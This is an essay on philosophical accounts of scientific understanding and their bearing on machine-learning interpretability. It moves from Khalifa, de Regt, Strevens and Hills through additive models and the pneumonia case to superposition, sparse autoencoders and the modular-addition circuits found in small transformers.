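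In Khalifa's example, Bill, a first-year student, knows that the sky is blue because blue light has a short wavelength. Susan, an atmospheric physicist, also knows how molecules in the air scatter light, that the Sun does not give off all colours equally, and that the upper atmosphere absorbs violet. She understands better than Bill because she grasps more of the correct explanations and how they fit together. She also understands better if she has considered plausible rival explanations, compared them by the best scientific methods, and based her beliefs on the result. Whether we say that Bill "understands" depends on the context. Khalifa says that what he knows about why his car moves counts as understanding by the standards of the road, but not by those of a repair shop.

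A student who has only memorised that the greenhouse effect is warming the planet would have minimal understanding on Khalifa's account, and none according to De Haro and de Regt. De Regt and Höhl, in another review of Khalifa's book, object that he requires too little for minimal understanding. A student may believe her professor's explanation of an electric circuit without knowing what would happen if someone replaced one of its lights with a resistor. Lawler sets a higher minimum than Khalifa in *Understanding Why, Knowing Why, and Cognitive Achievements*. She argues that someone can know that Julien has hiccups because he ate too quickly, but understands why only if he also knows something about how eating quickly leads to hiccups. Khalifa can reply that people who know such things understand better, which leaves a dispute about how much someone must know to understand at all.

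Khalifa also has a more fundamental criticism of de Regt's theory. James Bjorken's laws described the results of particle scattering but left many physicists dissatisfied. Feynman then proposed that the particles contain smaller parts, which physicists later identified with quarks, and this picture let physicists reason qualitatively about scattering. De Regt can say that Feynman made the explanation intelligible. Khalifa replies that intelligibility was only a means to "good old fashioned hypothesis testing", because physicists understood scattering once they had compared Feynman's model with its rivals and found it better.

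De Regt and Höhl answer that this ignores what the physicists said they wanted. One of them, Paschos, had complained that nobody seemed to understand what Bjorken's result meant. His complaint is evidence that they wanted to understand the result, but it doesn't show that ease of use was what they lacked. Feynman's model was easier to picture and also supplied the missing physics, so we can't tell from this case which of the two mattered.

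Khalifa (2023), in *Should Friends and Frenemies of Understanding be Friends?*, has since proposed combining the two accounts, so that the skills de Regt describes help scientists consider possible explanations and the comparisons Khalifa describes help them choose between them. According to Khalifa, Lawler and Shech's introduction to *Scientific Understanding and Representation*, de Regt is broadly sympathetic but worries that Khalifa's standard for comparing explanations may be too strict, since scientists can reasonably disagree about how well an explanation must fit the observations.

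### Hills's six abilities

The philosopher Alison Hills has made "grasp" specific enough to test. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she thinks a person needs six abilities to understand why p, where q is the reason. Some of these abilities concern a similar case, in which q′ is the reason for p′.

Suppose a carton of milk is sour (p) because it stood in a warm kitchen overnight (q). A second carton is still fresh (p′) because it stayed in the fridge (q′).

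| Ability | With the milk |
|---|---|
| Follow someone else's explanation of why p | Follow a flatmate who says that bacteria multiply in the warmth and turn the milk's sugar into acid |
| Explain why p in one's own words | Explain it to a child without repeating the flatmate's sentence |
| Infer p, or probably p, from q | Hear that the carton stood out all night and expect sour milk |
| Infer p′, or probably p′, from q′ | Hear that the other carton stayed in the fridge and expect fresh milk |
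| Give q when told p | Taste the sour milk and suggest that someone left it out |
| Give q′ when told p′ | Find the other carton fresh and suggest that it stayed cold |

Someone who has memorised "the milk is sour because it stood out" can answer most questions about the first carton. Questions about the second carton are a better test of understanding, especially if the case is new to that person, such as milk left on a cold porch in January. The two abilities to infer an outcome require only prediction, so a person could have both by using a chart of temperatures and days, without knowing why warm milk goes sour.

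Hills allows that people have these six abilities to different degrees, and that some cases may require additional ones. Khalifa objects that any such special ability is either more than understanding requires or already part of knowing an explanation scientifically. Understanding doesn't seem to require being able to explain something in one's own words. In another of Lipton's examples, someone plays with an orrery, a mechanical model of the solar system, and comes to see why planets sometimes appear to move backwards, but can't put it into words. Strevens accepts that she understands. It is harder to drop the requirement that someone be able to reason about the second carton, because we would hardly say that he understands why the milk went sour if he has no idea whether milk keeps in the fridge. Even if Khalifa is right that such abilities come with knowing the explanation, testing for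 them is a good way to find out whether someone knows it.

### Whether false models can give understanding

If understanding requires a correct explanation, it is puzzling that scientists learn so much from models they know to be false. Strevens's solution is to read an idealisation as a claim that certain factors make no difference to what is being explained. Under Boyle's law, doubling the pressure on a gas at constant temperature halves its volume. A physicist who explains this law with the ideal gas model sets the long-range forces between molecules to zero. On Strevens's reading, she is claiming that these forces make no difference to whether the law is approximately true. That is correct for a thin gas, but the forces do matter in a very dense gas, so the same model would explain its behaviour incorrectly.

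Catherine Elgin thinks truth matters less to understanding than this account implies. She calls useful idealisations "felicitous falsehoods" and argues that even a theory whose central claim is false can give some understanding. Copernicus held that the Earth travels round the Sun in a circle. Kepler replaced the circle with an ellipse, and later astronomers gave up the idea of absolute motion that both had relied on. Each step improved our understanding of the planets, and nobody claims science has reached the final truth about them.

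Duncan Pritchard replies that scientists can use an idealisation without believing it. That is true of a physicist who knows that no gas is ideal, but Copernicus believed that the planets' orbits were made up of circles. Strevens's approach handles his case better. Mars sometimes appears to move backwards because the Earth overtakes it on an inner orbit, and this happens whether the orbits are circles or ellipses. Copernicus therefore had a largely correct explanation of the apparent backward motion, despite being wrong about the orbits' shape.

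Others relax the demand for truth without giving it up. Jonathan Kvanvig requires only a person's central beliefs about a subject to be true, although it is unclear which beliefs are central. Khalifa requires explanations to be approximately true, and says that earlier scientists with false theories were at best "on the right track". De Regt and Höhl object that our own theories may also turn out to be false, in which case we may have no scientific understanding at all. This is a serious problem for anyone who demands exact truth, but less so for Khalifa, because a false theory can still be approximately true. Later physicists found Newton's theory of gravity to be approximately right in most everyday cases, whereas nothing like phlogiston exists.

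De Regt (2015), in *Scientific understanding*, holds that the crucial condition for understanding is intelligibility, not truth. His opponents ask how he can then exclude nonsense. Strevens's example is young-earth creationists, who believe that a great flood carved the Grand Canyon in about a year. They may grasp every part of their story, but they do not understand how the canyon formed. De Regt can agree, because his criterion for understanding phenomena (CUP) also requires an explanation to fit the observations, and theirs does not. Just-so stories are harder for him to exclude because they do fit the observations.

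Angela Potochnik's view overlaps with Strevens's, although she says that science aims at understanding instead of truth. According to Khalifa and colleagues, she thinks that scientists look for causal patterns, which exist whether or not anyone notices them, and that a simplified model can reveal a real pattern. Scientists' interests determine only which patterns they look for. Potochnik and Strevens would therefore both say that a pendulum model with a massless string gets something right about real pendulums.

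### What each side would ask of a learned model

Suppose that a dairy trains a network on its delivery records that accurately predicts which cartons will go sour early. The network relies on the day of delivery, which predicts souring because the Monday lorry has a faulty cooling unit. Strevens and Khalifa would say that, despite the correct predictions, nobody at the dairy understands the souring until someone finds out about the lorry and sees how warmth spoils milk. Khalifa would say that a manager who had also ruled out other causes, such as a dirty tank, understood it better.

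De Regt would also want an explanation, but he would ask whether the staff can use it, for example to predict what will happen if the dairy swaps its lorries. Elgin could accept a model that is only true enough, such as one that treats every carton in a lorry as equally warm.

The two sides also differ over explanations of the network itself. An engineer might say that the network predicts early souring for any carton delivered on a Monday, and leave out thousands of small weights. If those weights almost never change a prediction, Strevens can accept her account as an idealisation. If they determine the prediction for a tenth of the cartons, she has no correct explanation of those predictions, though de Regt might still find her account intelligible and good enough for some purposes. If the only accurate explanation were too long for anyone to follow, Trout would still prefer it to a simple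 one that was wrong, but Strevens would say that nobody understood why the network made its predictions.

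## Intelligibility as a property of simple kinds of model

The dairy's staff had to find out after training that their network relied on the day of delivery. One tradition in machine learning tries to avoid this work by training only models that people can read from the start. On this view, intelligibility belongs to certain kinds of model, such as short lists of rules, small decision trees and sums of a few terms.

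Ryszard Michalski, who wrote programs that learn general descriptions from examples, made this a requirement in the early 1980s. He wanted a program to express its results much as a human expert would after studying the same data. From the dairy's records, it would have to produce a statement like "cartons delivered on a Monday go sour early" rather than a list of weights.

In 1988 Donald Michie, a pioneer of artificial intelligence, distinguished three levels of machine learning. In weak learning, a program's predictions improve as it gets more data. In strong learning, the program also expresses in symbols what it has learned, as the Monday rule does. In ultra-strong learning, the program also teaches people its rule, and they then do better than people who have only studied the data. The Monday rule would meet this last standard if staff who had been taught it could pick out bad cartons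 better than colleagues who had only studied the delivery records.

Michie's strong level concerns the form of the result, while his ultra-strong level concerns what people can do with it. Accuracy was much easier to measure than either, so most 1990s definitions of machine learning mention only accuracy, and nobody tested the ultra-strong level on people for about thirty years. Yin Lou, Rich Caruana and Johannes Gehrke, writing about "intelligible models" in 2012, also judged intelligibility by the model's form.

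### Three senses of transparency

Zachary Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, complained that researchers kept calling models interpretable without saying what they meant. He separated three senses in which a model can be transparent:

- A model is simulatable if a person can take an input and the model's parameters and work through every step to the prediction in a reasonable time.
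- It is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning. Lipton takes this to be what Lou and his colleagues meant by "intelligible".
- It is algorithmically transparent if people understand the training procedure, for example well enough to prove that it will settle on a single solution.

The two-unit network that computes a distance is simulatable, because it needs only a few sums, and decomposable, because each unit handles one case. Its training is less transparent, because it might end with the weights 1, −1 and 1 or with 2, −2 and 0.5. Training is more transparent for a linear model, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds the results. According to Lipton, people can prove that a linear model's training reaches a unique solution.

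Simulatability can mean either that a person can follow how a model makes a single prediction or that they can grasp the whole model at once. A decision tree reaches each prediction through a series of yes-or-no questions. With twenty questions in the series, the tree can have over a million branches, so anyone could follow one patient's path through it, but nobody could grasp the whole tree.

Lipton also warns that part of a model may seem to have an obvious meaning when it doesn't. A linear model that predicts who will catch flu may give vaccination a positive weight if it leaves out old age, infancy and weak immunity, and a negative weight if it includes them. Someone could read the first model's weight correctly and still wrongly conclude that vaccination raises the risk of flu.

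None of these senses is the same as de Regt and Dieks's test. Simulatability even requires exact calculation, which their test rules out. A person can work through six weights many times without noticing that swapping the inputs leaves the output unchanged.

### Additive models

Lou, Caruana and Gehrke worked with generalised additive models, which statisticians had invented in the 1980s. Such a model gives each input a score and adds up the scores. In 2013, with Giles Hooker, they added terms for pairs of inputs:

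g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σ fᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Suppose y is 1 if a patient dies and 0 if she survives. E[y], the expected value of y, is her probability of dying, p. The function g puts this probability on a scale where scores can be added, usually the log odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). The baseline β₀ is the same for everyone. Each fᵢ is a curve that gives the score for one input, such as age. Each fᵢⱼ, which people can view as a heat map, gives the score for a combination of two inputs. If every fᵢ is a straight line and there are no pair terms, the model is logistic regression, a standard linear method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes.

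Here is a risk score for one patient with pneumonia. All the numbers are invented.

| Term | Patient | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Same for everyone | −2.2 |
| Age | 80 | +0.3 |
| Breathing rate | 40 a minute | +0.5 |
| Asthma | Yes | −0.3 |
| Age and breathing rate together | 80 and 40 | +0.2 |
| Total | | −1.5 |

We convert the total into a probability by calculating 1/(1 + e^1.5), which is about 18 percent. The baseline alone would give 10 percent. If the patient's breathing slowed to 24 a minute, her score for breathing might fall to −0.2 and the pair term to 0. The total would then be −2.4 and her risk about 8 percent.

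In a model without pair terms, changing one input from a to b always changes the total by fᵢ(b) − fᵢ(a), whatever the other inputs are. A doctor who has seen the curve for breathing rate therefore knows which way a change in breathing rate will move any patient's risk, without calculating anything. CIR, the version of de Regt and Dieks's test that applies to representations, requires this kind of foresight. If breathing rate is also part of a pair term, she has to look at the other input in the pair too. In most neural networks, the effect of one input can depend on all the others at once.

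### The pneumonia case

In the mid-1990s, researchers trained models to predict which patients with pneumonia would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues) reports that neural networks were the most accurate, as measured by AUC, the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random survivor. AUC is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect model. On one set of patients, the neural network scored 0.86 and logistic regression 0.77, but on another the network led by only about 0.02.

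The team had also trained a program that learns rules. It was less accurate than the network, but people could read its rules, one of which was that a history of asthma lowers a patient's risk of dying from pneumonia. Doctors regard asthma as a serious danger to people with pneumonia, but when the researchers asked them about the rule, they said the pattern in the data was probably real. Hospitals usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where treatment was so effective that they were less likely to die than other patients. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* (Caruana, 2017) adds that asthmatics probably also notice breathing problems early and get help sooner.

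The rule therefore described the records correctly, but using it to decide admissions would have been dangerous. A hospital that sent asthmatics home as low-risk patients would have denied them the treatment that made their risk low.

The researchers assumed that the neural network had picked up the same pattern. They knew several ways to correct it, such as retraining the network without the asthmatic patients, but they rejected the network because they couldn't tell what else might be wrong with it. If pregnant women also received extra care, for example, the network might have learned that pregnancy lowers the risk. They preferred logistic regression. It had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but they could correct that error by changing one weight.

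About twenty years later, Caruana and colleagues trained additive models on the second set of patients, 14,199 people described by 46 features. They also tried a much larger problem, predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. The table gives the AUC of each method.

| Method | Death from pneumonia | Return to hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |
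| Random forest (many trees that vote) | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
| Boosted trees (each corrects the ones before it) | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |
| Additive model | 0.8542 | 0.7795 |
| Additive model with pair terms | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |

The pneumonia model with pair terms had 56 terms, and the asthma term again lowered the predicted risk. Caruana and colleagues saw from the other graphs that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered it, probably for similar reasons. The rule learner of the 1990s had not revealed the problem with chest pain. The graph for heart rate had such a strange shape that the researchers checked the data and found no recorded heart rates between 40 and 120. Whoever entered the data had apparently treated every rate in that range as normal and written 0.

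An expert can repair such a model by hand. In the invented example above, deleting the asthma term raises the patient's risk from 18 to 23 percent, and changing it to +0.3 raises it to 29 percent. Caruana and colleagues shift every term to average zero over the training patients, so removing one does not bias the predictions as a whole.

The case is good evidence that people can catch errors in readable models that an accuracy score would miss. It is weaker evidence about the neural network, since nobody checked whether it had learned the asthma pattern. The graphs showed that the model gave asthmatics a lower risk, but not that anything was wrong, and doctors who knew how hospitals treat asthma had to explain the pattern. The researchers understood the model as soon as they read the graph, but they needed the doctors' explanation to understand the deaths. Caruana points out that an insurer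 forecasting deaths should keep the asthma term as it is, because the pattern is an error only for someone deciding whom to admit.

### What readable models cost in accuracy

In 2019 the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that people making high-stakes decisions should use interpretable models instead of training black boxes and explaining them afterwards. According to *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026), the core of the argument is that an explanation added after training only approximates the black box, so it may misrepresent how the black box reached its decision. An interpretable model shows exactly how it reaches its decisions. If the added explanation matched the black box in every case, people could use the explanation instead.

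This argument would be much weaker if readable models predicted badly, since patients might reasonably prefer an unreadable model that saved more lives. Lipton makes this objection, warning that doctors' short-term trust in transparent models may conflict with the longer-term goal of better health care. Rudin replies that readable models often lose no accuracy when their inputs are already meaningful.

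The pneumonia results and some older work support her. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) cites Hand's finding that simple models often achieved more than 90 percent of the predictive power of complex ones on a standard collection of datasets. According to Billa and colleagues, a recent comparison by Kruschel and others, mostly of additive models, also found strong evidence against the trade-off. Billa and colleagues tested sixteen readable methods on 216 tables of data. They included no black boxes, so their results can't show how much accuracy is lost by choosing a readable method, but they do show that some readable methods perform better than others. When the task was to predict a quantity, additive models made from boosted trees and programs that search for a formula did best, and linear models came near the bottom.

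*TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) tested this more directly by comparing 16 kinds of model on 51 tabular datasets, selected by hand from 1,053. It rated the models by Elo, the rating system used in chess, with an untuned random forest set at 1000. The table shows four of the models after tuning, with several tuned versions of each combined. The last column gives how much lower the best model's error was than each model's, averaged over the datasets.

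| Model | Elo | Best model's error was lower by |
|---|---|---|
| RealMLP, a neural network | 1569 | 6.4% |
| LightGBM, boosted trees | 1532 | 8.3% |
| Explainable Boosting Machine, an additive model | 1292 | 14.4% |
| Linear model | 919 | 30.6% |

These ratings imply that the neural network would beat the additive model on about five tables in six. Elo ignores the size of each win, though, and the gap in errors is more moderate. With default settings, the additive model (1202) was about level with LightGBM (1206), so it fell behind mainly because it gained less from tuning and combining. The additive model usually lost some accuracy on these tables, though Rudin may still be right that there is often no loss. Whether a hospital should accept such a loss depends on how much harm each error would do and on how likely the data are to contain a hidden pattern like the asthma one.

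The competition has since become stronger. Neuralk-AI's *Seldon TFM family* (2026) describes tabular foundation models. Developers train these neural networks once, typically on artificial tables, and the networks can then make predictions for a new table without further training. In November 2026 such networks led the TabArena ranking, ahead of tuned boosted trees. Neuralk-AI's Seldon, which has 213 million parameters, ranked fourth of 109 entries.

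*Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) finds additive models competitive on tabular data, particularly small datasets, but less accurate when the outcome depends mainly on many inputs acting together. Neuralk-AI tested an extreme case, in which the answer depends on whether an odd number of eight yes-or-no inputs are "yes". Only three models solved it, two of them Neuralk-AI's. An additive model with pair terms cannot express this rule, because knowing any two of the inputs gives no information about the answer. Yet people can state the rule in a sentence and apply it by counting. A class of models that people find easy to read may therefore exclude rules that they find easy to understand.

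Additive models are also not always as readable as their supporters suggest. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, argues that their curves and heat maps are often so irregular that practitioners can't interpret them or check them against what they know. Caruana and colleagues had already met this problem in their pneumonia model, whose risk curve for age had small jumps at 67 and 86. They could not say whether the jumps came from retirement, from doctors treating the very old differently, or from chance. Smoother curves made the model less accurate.

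Koike's solution is to restrict each term to a single smooth hump or dip over two inputs. One such model, trained on data about the Titanic's passengers, has three terms, one of which raises the predicted chance of survival for women in first class. With fifteen terms, Koike's method predicted roughly as well as ordinary additive models on six tables of data. In predicting bicycle hire, its typical error was 66, compared with 100 for an additive model without pair terms and 49 for one with unrestricted pair terms. Adding terms generally improved the predictions but gave people more to inspect, so there is a trade-off between accuracy and ease of reading even among readable models.

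### Photographs and language

Tables suit additive models because each column already has a meaning, such as age or temperature. Individual pixels in a photograph don't, so a curve showing how one pixel's brightness affects the chance that the picture contains a dog would be useless, since the dog could be anywhere. A colour photograph 224 pixels square has 150,528 input numbers, so a model could have over 11 billion pair terms, and it would still miss any pattern that depends on three or more pixels together. In language, a word's contribution also depends on the words around it. For example, "not" reverses the meaning of "good" in one sentence and has nothing to do with it in another.

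No readable model competes with large neural networks on photographs or language. This does not refute Rudin's claim about accuracy, which concerns data with meaningful inputs, but her advice offers no substitute for the networks that people use most. Some researchers try to make those networks more readable by training them to be sparse, with most of their weights at zero.

People can also design meaningful inputs by hand and give them to a simple model. Lipton observes that linear models often need heavily engineered inputs to match deep networks, and these inputs are then hard to interpret. He and his colleagues found this with medical records collected over time, where linear models came close to a neural network only by losing decomposability.

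### Form and size

Lipton denies that linear models, rule lists or decision trees are intelligible merely because of their kind. A linear model with thousands of inputs may be harder to simulate than a small neural network. Caruana and colleagues' model for predicting hospital readmission, for example, had 4,456 terms, so a person who needed five seconds to look up and add each one would take over six hours to work out one prediction. Anyone who can do arithmetic could run the two-unit network in under a minute.

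Caruana and colleagues sorted this model's terms by how much each contributed to a particular patient's risk, rather than trying to read them all. They found that often fewer than a hundred mattered. For one patient with a 93 percent predicted chance of returning to the hospital, the four largest contributions came from the number of hospital stays: 40 in all, 19 in the past year, 10 in the past six months and 4 in the past three. A doctor can see from these counts why the predicted risk is so high.

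She can also see that another stay would matter, though she can't tell this from any one curve, because another stay would change all four counts. In a model with thousands of overlapping inputs, she would have to know which inputs change together before she could say how a change in the patient would affect the prediction.

The additive form still helps, because a network with as many inputs would have no separate curves to consult. But people may still be unable to predict what an additive model will do, and those who treat intelligibility as a matter of form tend to limit size as well. Gambhir and colleagues call interpretability primarily a feature of a model's form, yet their examples from machine learning are "shallow" decision trees and "simple" linear models. Billa and colleagues limited their trees to six levels because deeper ones would typically have hundreds or thousands of nodes.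 If size matters this much, knowing that a model is linear or a neural network is not enough to tell whether it is intelligible.

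## The view that trained networks can be made intelligible by finding their parts

InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs, contains a group of units that detect curves. The group has more than 50,000 parameters, but the researchers who studied it wrote that "just a few English sentences" can describe what those parameters do. Early units respond to short edges, later ones combine the edges into lines and slight curves, and units after that combine these into full curves.

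*Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) defines mechanistic interpretability as studying a network's inner computations and translating them into algorithms that people can understand. Researchers in the field hope that training leaves a network with parts whose roles people can name, and that someone who knows the parts can reason about the network without reading its weights. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents in its activations, such as a curve. A circuit is a set of connected features or units that together carry out a recognisable computation, such as detecting curves.

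If this is right, a network can be unreadable as a list of weights and still have a readable description at another level. Lillicrap and Kording left this possibility open.

### Why single units are hard to name

The obvious parts of a network are its units. Some units respond to one recognisable thing, but many are "polysemantic", meaning they respond to several unrelated things. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, say that it seems rare for a unit in a large language model to match a single clean feature.

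They explain this with the superposition hypothesis. In a layer with only two units, the two activations mark a point on a plane. A feature can be a direction on that plane, and the distance along it shows how strongly the feature is present. Only two directions can be at right angles to each other, but a network can fit in five features by spacing their directions 72 degrees apart, like the corners of a pentagon.

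| Feature present | First unit | Second unit |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 |
| B | 0.31 | 0.95 |
| C | −0.81 | 0.59 |
| D | −0.81 | −0.59 |
| E | 0.31 | −0.95 |

The first unit is positive for A, B and E, so anyone who studied only that unit would call it polysemantic, although every feature has its own direction. A later unit can still detect A by measuring how far the point lies in A's direction. The reading is 1 for A, 0.31 for B or E, and negative for C or D, so a threshold of 0.4 picks out A.

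This works only while the features rarely occur together. If B and E are both present, their activations add up to 0.62 and 0. The later unit then activates for A, which is absent, and similar detectors for B and E do not activate, although both are present. Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to store five features in two dimensions, and the results fitted this reasoning. When the features were common, the network stored the two most important at right angles and left out the rest. When each feature was absent 90 percent of the time, it stored all five as a pentagon.

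Two dimensions leave little room for extra features, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of units, so a large layer could hold far more features than it has units. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) adds that rare features are the natural candidates for such packing, while frequent or safety-critical ones may need directions with less interference. Elhage and colleagues used artificial data and were very unsure how far their results apply to real networks. The pentagon shows that superposition can make units misleading, but it doesn't show that superposition is the cause whenever units are misleading.

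### Separating the features

If features are directions, researchers have to find the directions. One tool for this is a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained on the activations of the first. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, used this version:

c = max(0, Mx + b)

x̂ = Mᵀc

Here x is the list of activations, and each row of the table of numbers M is a candidate feature direction. The list c says how strongly each candidate is present, b is a list of adjustable offsets, and x̂ is an attempt to rebuild x by adding up the directions in the amounts given by c. There are usually more candidates than units. Training adjusts M and b to make this loss small:

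L = ‖x − x̂‖² + α‖c‖₁

The first term is the squared difference between the activations and the rebuilt version. The second term is the sum of the entries of c, multiplied by a number α that the researchers choose. It favours descriptions with few features.

Suppose only B is present in the pentagon, so the activations are 0.31 and 0.95. An autoencoder could rebuild them perfectly by using B's direction once, or by using the first unit's direction 0.31 times and the second unit's 0.95 times. The penalty is α × 1 for the first description and α × 1.26 for the second, so training favours the first. Cunningham and colleagues also fixed the length of each row of M, because the autoencoder could otherwise shrink the penalty by using longer directions and smaller amounts.

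The autoencoder does not label the directions it finds, so someone still has to work out what each one stands for. In a small language model, Cunningham and colleagues found a direction that was active almost only on apostrophes. Removing it mainly lowered the model's score for "s" as the next piece of text, as one would expect if the model used the direction to complete words like "let's".

They tested descriptions in bulk by having a language model write one for each direction from sample texts and then use it to predict the direction's activity on other texts. The score is the correlation between the predicted and the real activity. A description can sound informative but predict little, as with "legal terms and court case references", which scored only 0.19. A direction described as the letter W and words beginning with it scored 0.55. In early layers the directions scored much better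 on average than those from other methods, but in the last layer they scored hardly any better.

The rebuilt activations also never quite match the originals, and *RAVEL* (2024) points out that the larger this error, the less faithful the description is to the network. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, list other problems, including duplicate features, features that never become active, and features that change when researchers repeat the training from a different random start. Researchers have nevertheless applied the method to language models with billions of parameters.

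### A network that adds by turning

The most complete success so far is with a much smaller network. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained networks to add numbers modulo 113, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing the sum by 113. Hours on a clock work the same way, so three hours after ten o'clock is one o'clock. Their main network was a transformer, the type used in today's language models, with one layer and over 220,000 weights. They trained it on 30 percent of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. It soon got all of these right but failed on the others. Only after about 10,000 passes through the data did it learn to answer nearly all of the others too.

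Nanda and colleagues found that the network places the numbers around a circle and adds them by adding angles. For inputs a and b it first produces the sines and cosines of wa and wb, where w = 2πk/113 and k is a whole number called the frequency. It then multiplies and combines them according to two identities from school trigonometry:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

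Finally, it gives every possible answer c a score:

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc)

It does this at several frequencies, adds up the scores and answers with the highest.

We can do 3 + 5 modulo 7 by hand. The sum is 8, so the answer should be 1. With k = 1, each step round the circle is a seventh of a turn, or about 51.4 degrees. The four starting numbers are cos(3w) = −0.901, sin(3w) = 0.434, cos(5w) = −0.223 and sin(5w) = −0.975. Then

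cos(8w) = (−0.901)(−0.223) − (0.434)(−0.975) ≈ 0.62

sin(8w) = (0.434)(−0.223) + (−0.901)(−0.975) ≈ 0.78.

These are the cosine and sine of 51.4 degrees, the angle of 1 on the circle. The table gives the score of each answer at three frequencies.

| Answer c | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
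| 3 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |
| 4 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |
| 6 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |

The answer 1 scores highest because 3 + 5 − 1 is 7, which gives a whole number of turns at every frequency, where the cosine is at its maximum. Every other answer leaves a fraction of a turn. The lead at one frequency is only 0.38, but the second-best answer differs from one frequency to the next, so adding the scores widens the lead to 3.5. The extra frequencies matter much more with 113 numbers on the circle, because the best wrong answer at any single frequency scores 0.998, compared with 1 for the correct answer. The trained network used the five frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

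### Testing the account by removing parts

Nanda and colleagues found that a weighted sum of these cosines accounts for 95 percent of the variation in the network's scores. Because people are good at finding patterns after the fact, the researchers also changed the network and measured its loss. The loss is close to zero when the network assigns almost all of the probability to the right answer, and about 4.7 when it assigns equal probability to each of the 113 answers.

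| Change to the network | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Formulas replace 433 of the 512 hidden units | 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| The scores keep only the five frequencies | 0.7 × 10⁻⁷ |
| The hidden activations keep only ten directions, a sine and a cosine for each frequency | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| The hidden activations lose those ten directions | 5.27 |

Deleting any one of the five frequencies from the scores also raised the loss considerably. The network therefore depends on the parts in the account and does slightly better without the rest. Strevens could accept the account as an idealisation, since the omitted parts make almost no difference to the network's answers.

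The account also helped the researchers learn something about training that they could not have seen in the network's answers. By tracking the five frequencies, they found that the network built its circuit between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes through the data, while its loss on unseen pairs barely changed. The sudden improvement came afterwards, as the network lost the answers it had memorised.

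*A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found the same trigonometry in another network, an image generator that had learned to add numbers shown as pictures.

### The same sums by another method

*The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) showed that small changes in a network's design can lead it to learn a different algorithm for addition. The method that Nanda and colleagues found, which the paper calls the Clock, relies on multiplication. A transformer can multiply using its attention mechanism, the part that lets it weigh some inputs by others. When Zhong and colleagues held the attention constant, the network still learned to add perfectly, but by a method they call the Pizza.

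The Pizza network also puts the numbers on a circle, but then takes the point midway between the two inputs. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre, so the network can find the sum by working out which slice of the circle the midpoint falls in. The score for each answer is

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c)).

The second factor is the Clock's score. The first factor shrinks as the two inputs approach opposite sides of the circle, because their midpoint is then close to the centre, where the slices are narrow. To illustrate the difference, the table gives the score of the right answer at k = 1 for four pairs that add up to 1 modulo 7.

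| Pair | Clock | Pizza |
|---|---|---|
| 4 + 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 + 1 | 1 | 0.90 |
| 3 + 5 | 1 | 0.62 |
| 2 + 6 | 1 | 0.22 |

At k = 2, inputs 2 and 6 are close together on the circle, and their Pizza score is 0.90. A network with several circles can therefore compensate when a pair scores low on one of them.

Zhong and colleagues checked this by cutting a trained Pizza network down to a single circle. It then got only 32.8 percent of sums right and failed completely when the inputs differed by particular amounts, as the Pizza formula predicts. With three circles it got 91.4 percent right, while a Clock network cut down to three circles still got everything right. The Pizza formula also accounted for 99 percent of the variation in the reduced network's scores, compared with 75 percent for the Clock formula. A researcher who had tried only the Clock formula might have mistaken it for a fairly good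 explanation.

Many of the networks used neither method. Of the one-layer networks that learned to add perfectly, only 34 percent arranged the numbers in circles by the paper's strict measure, and 6 to 12 percent of those with two to four layers did. Zhong and colleagues varied the design of the networks, so these shares are weak evidence of how common the Clock is in ordinary transformers. They left the other networks, some of which arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, for later study. Researchers had therefore explained only some of the solutions that networks learn, even for a task that can be stated in one line.

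### Networks as mechanisms

Philosophers described this kind of explanation before anyone applied it to networks. William Bechtel and Adele Abrahamsen define a mechanism as a structure that performs a function through its parts, what the parts do, and how they are organised. Biologists explain blood circulation this way, by describing what the heart, valves and vessels do and how they are connected.

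In *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, Kästner and Crook (2024) argue that researchers should study complex networks as biologists study organisms. They describe three activities. Decomposition divides what the system does into simpler functions, localisation assigns each function to a part of the system, and recomposition puts the system back together using what researchers have learned. In the addition network, the simpler functions are placing numbers on circles, adding angles and scoring answers, and Nanda and colleagues located each in particular layers.

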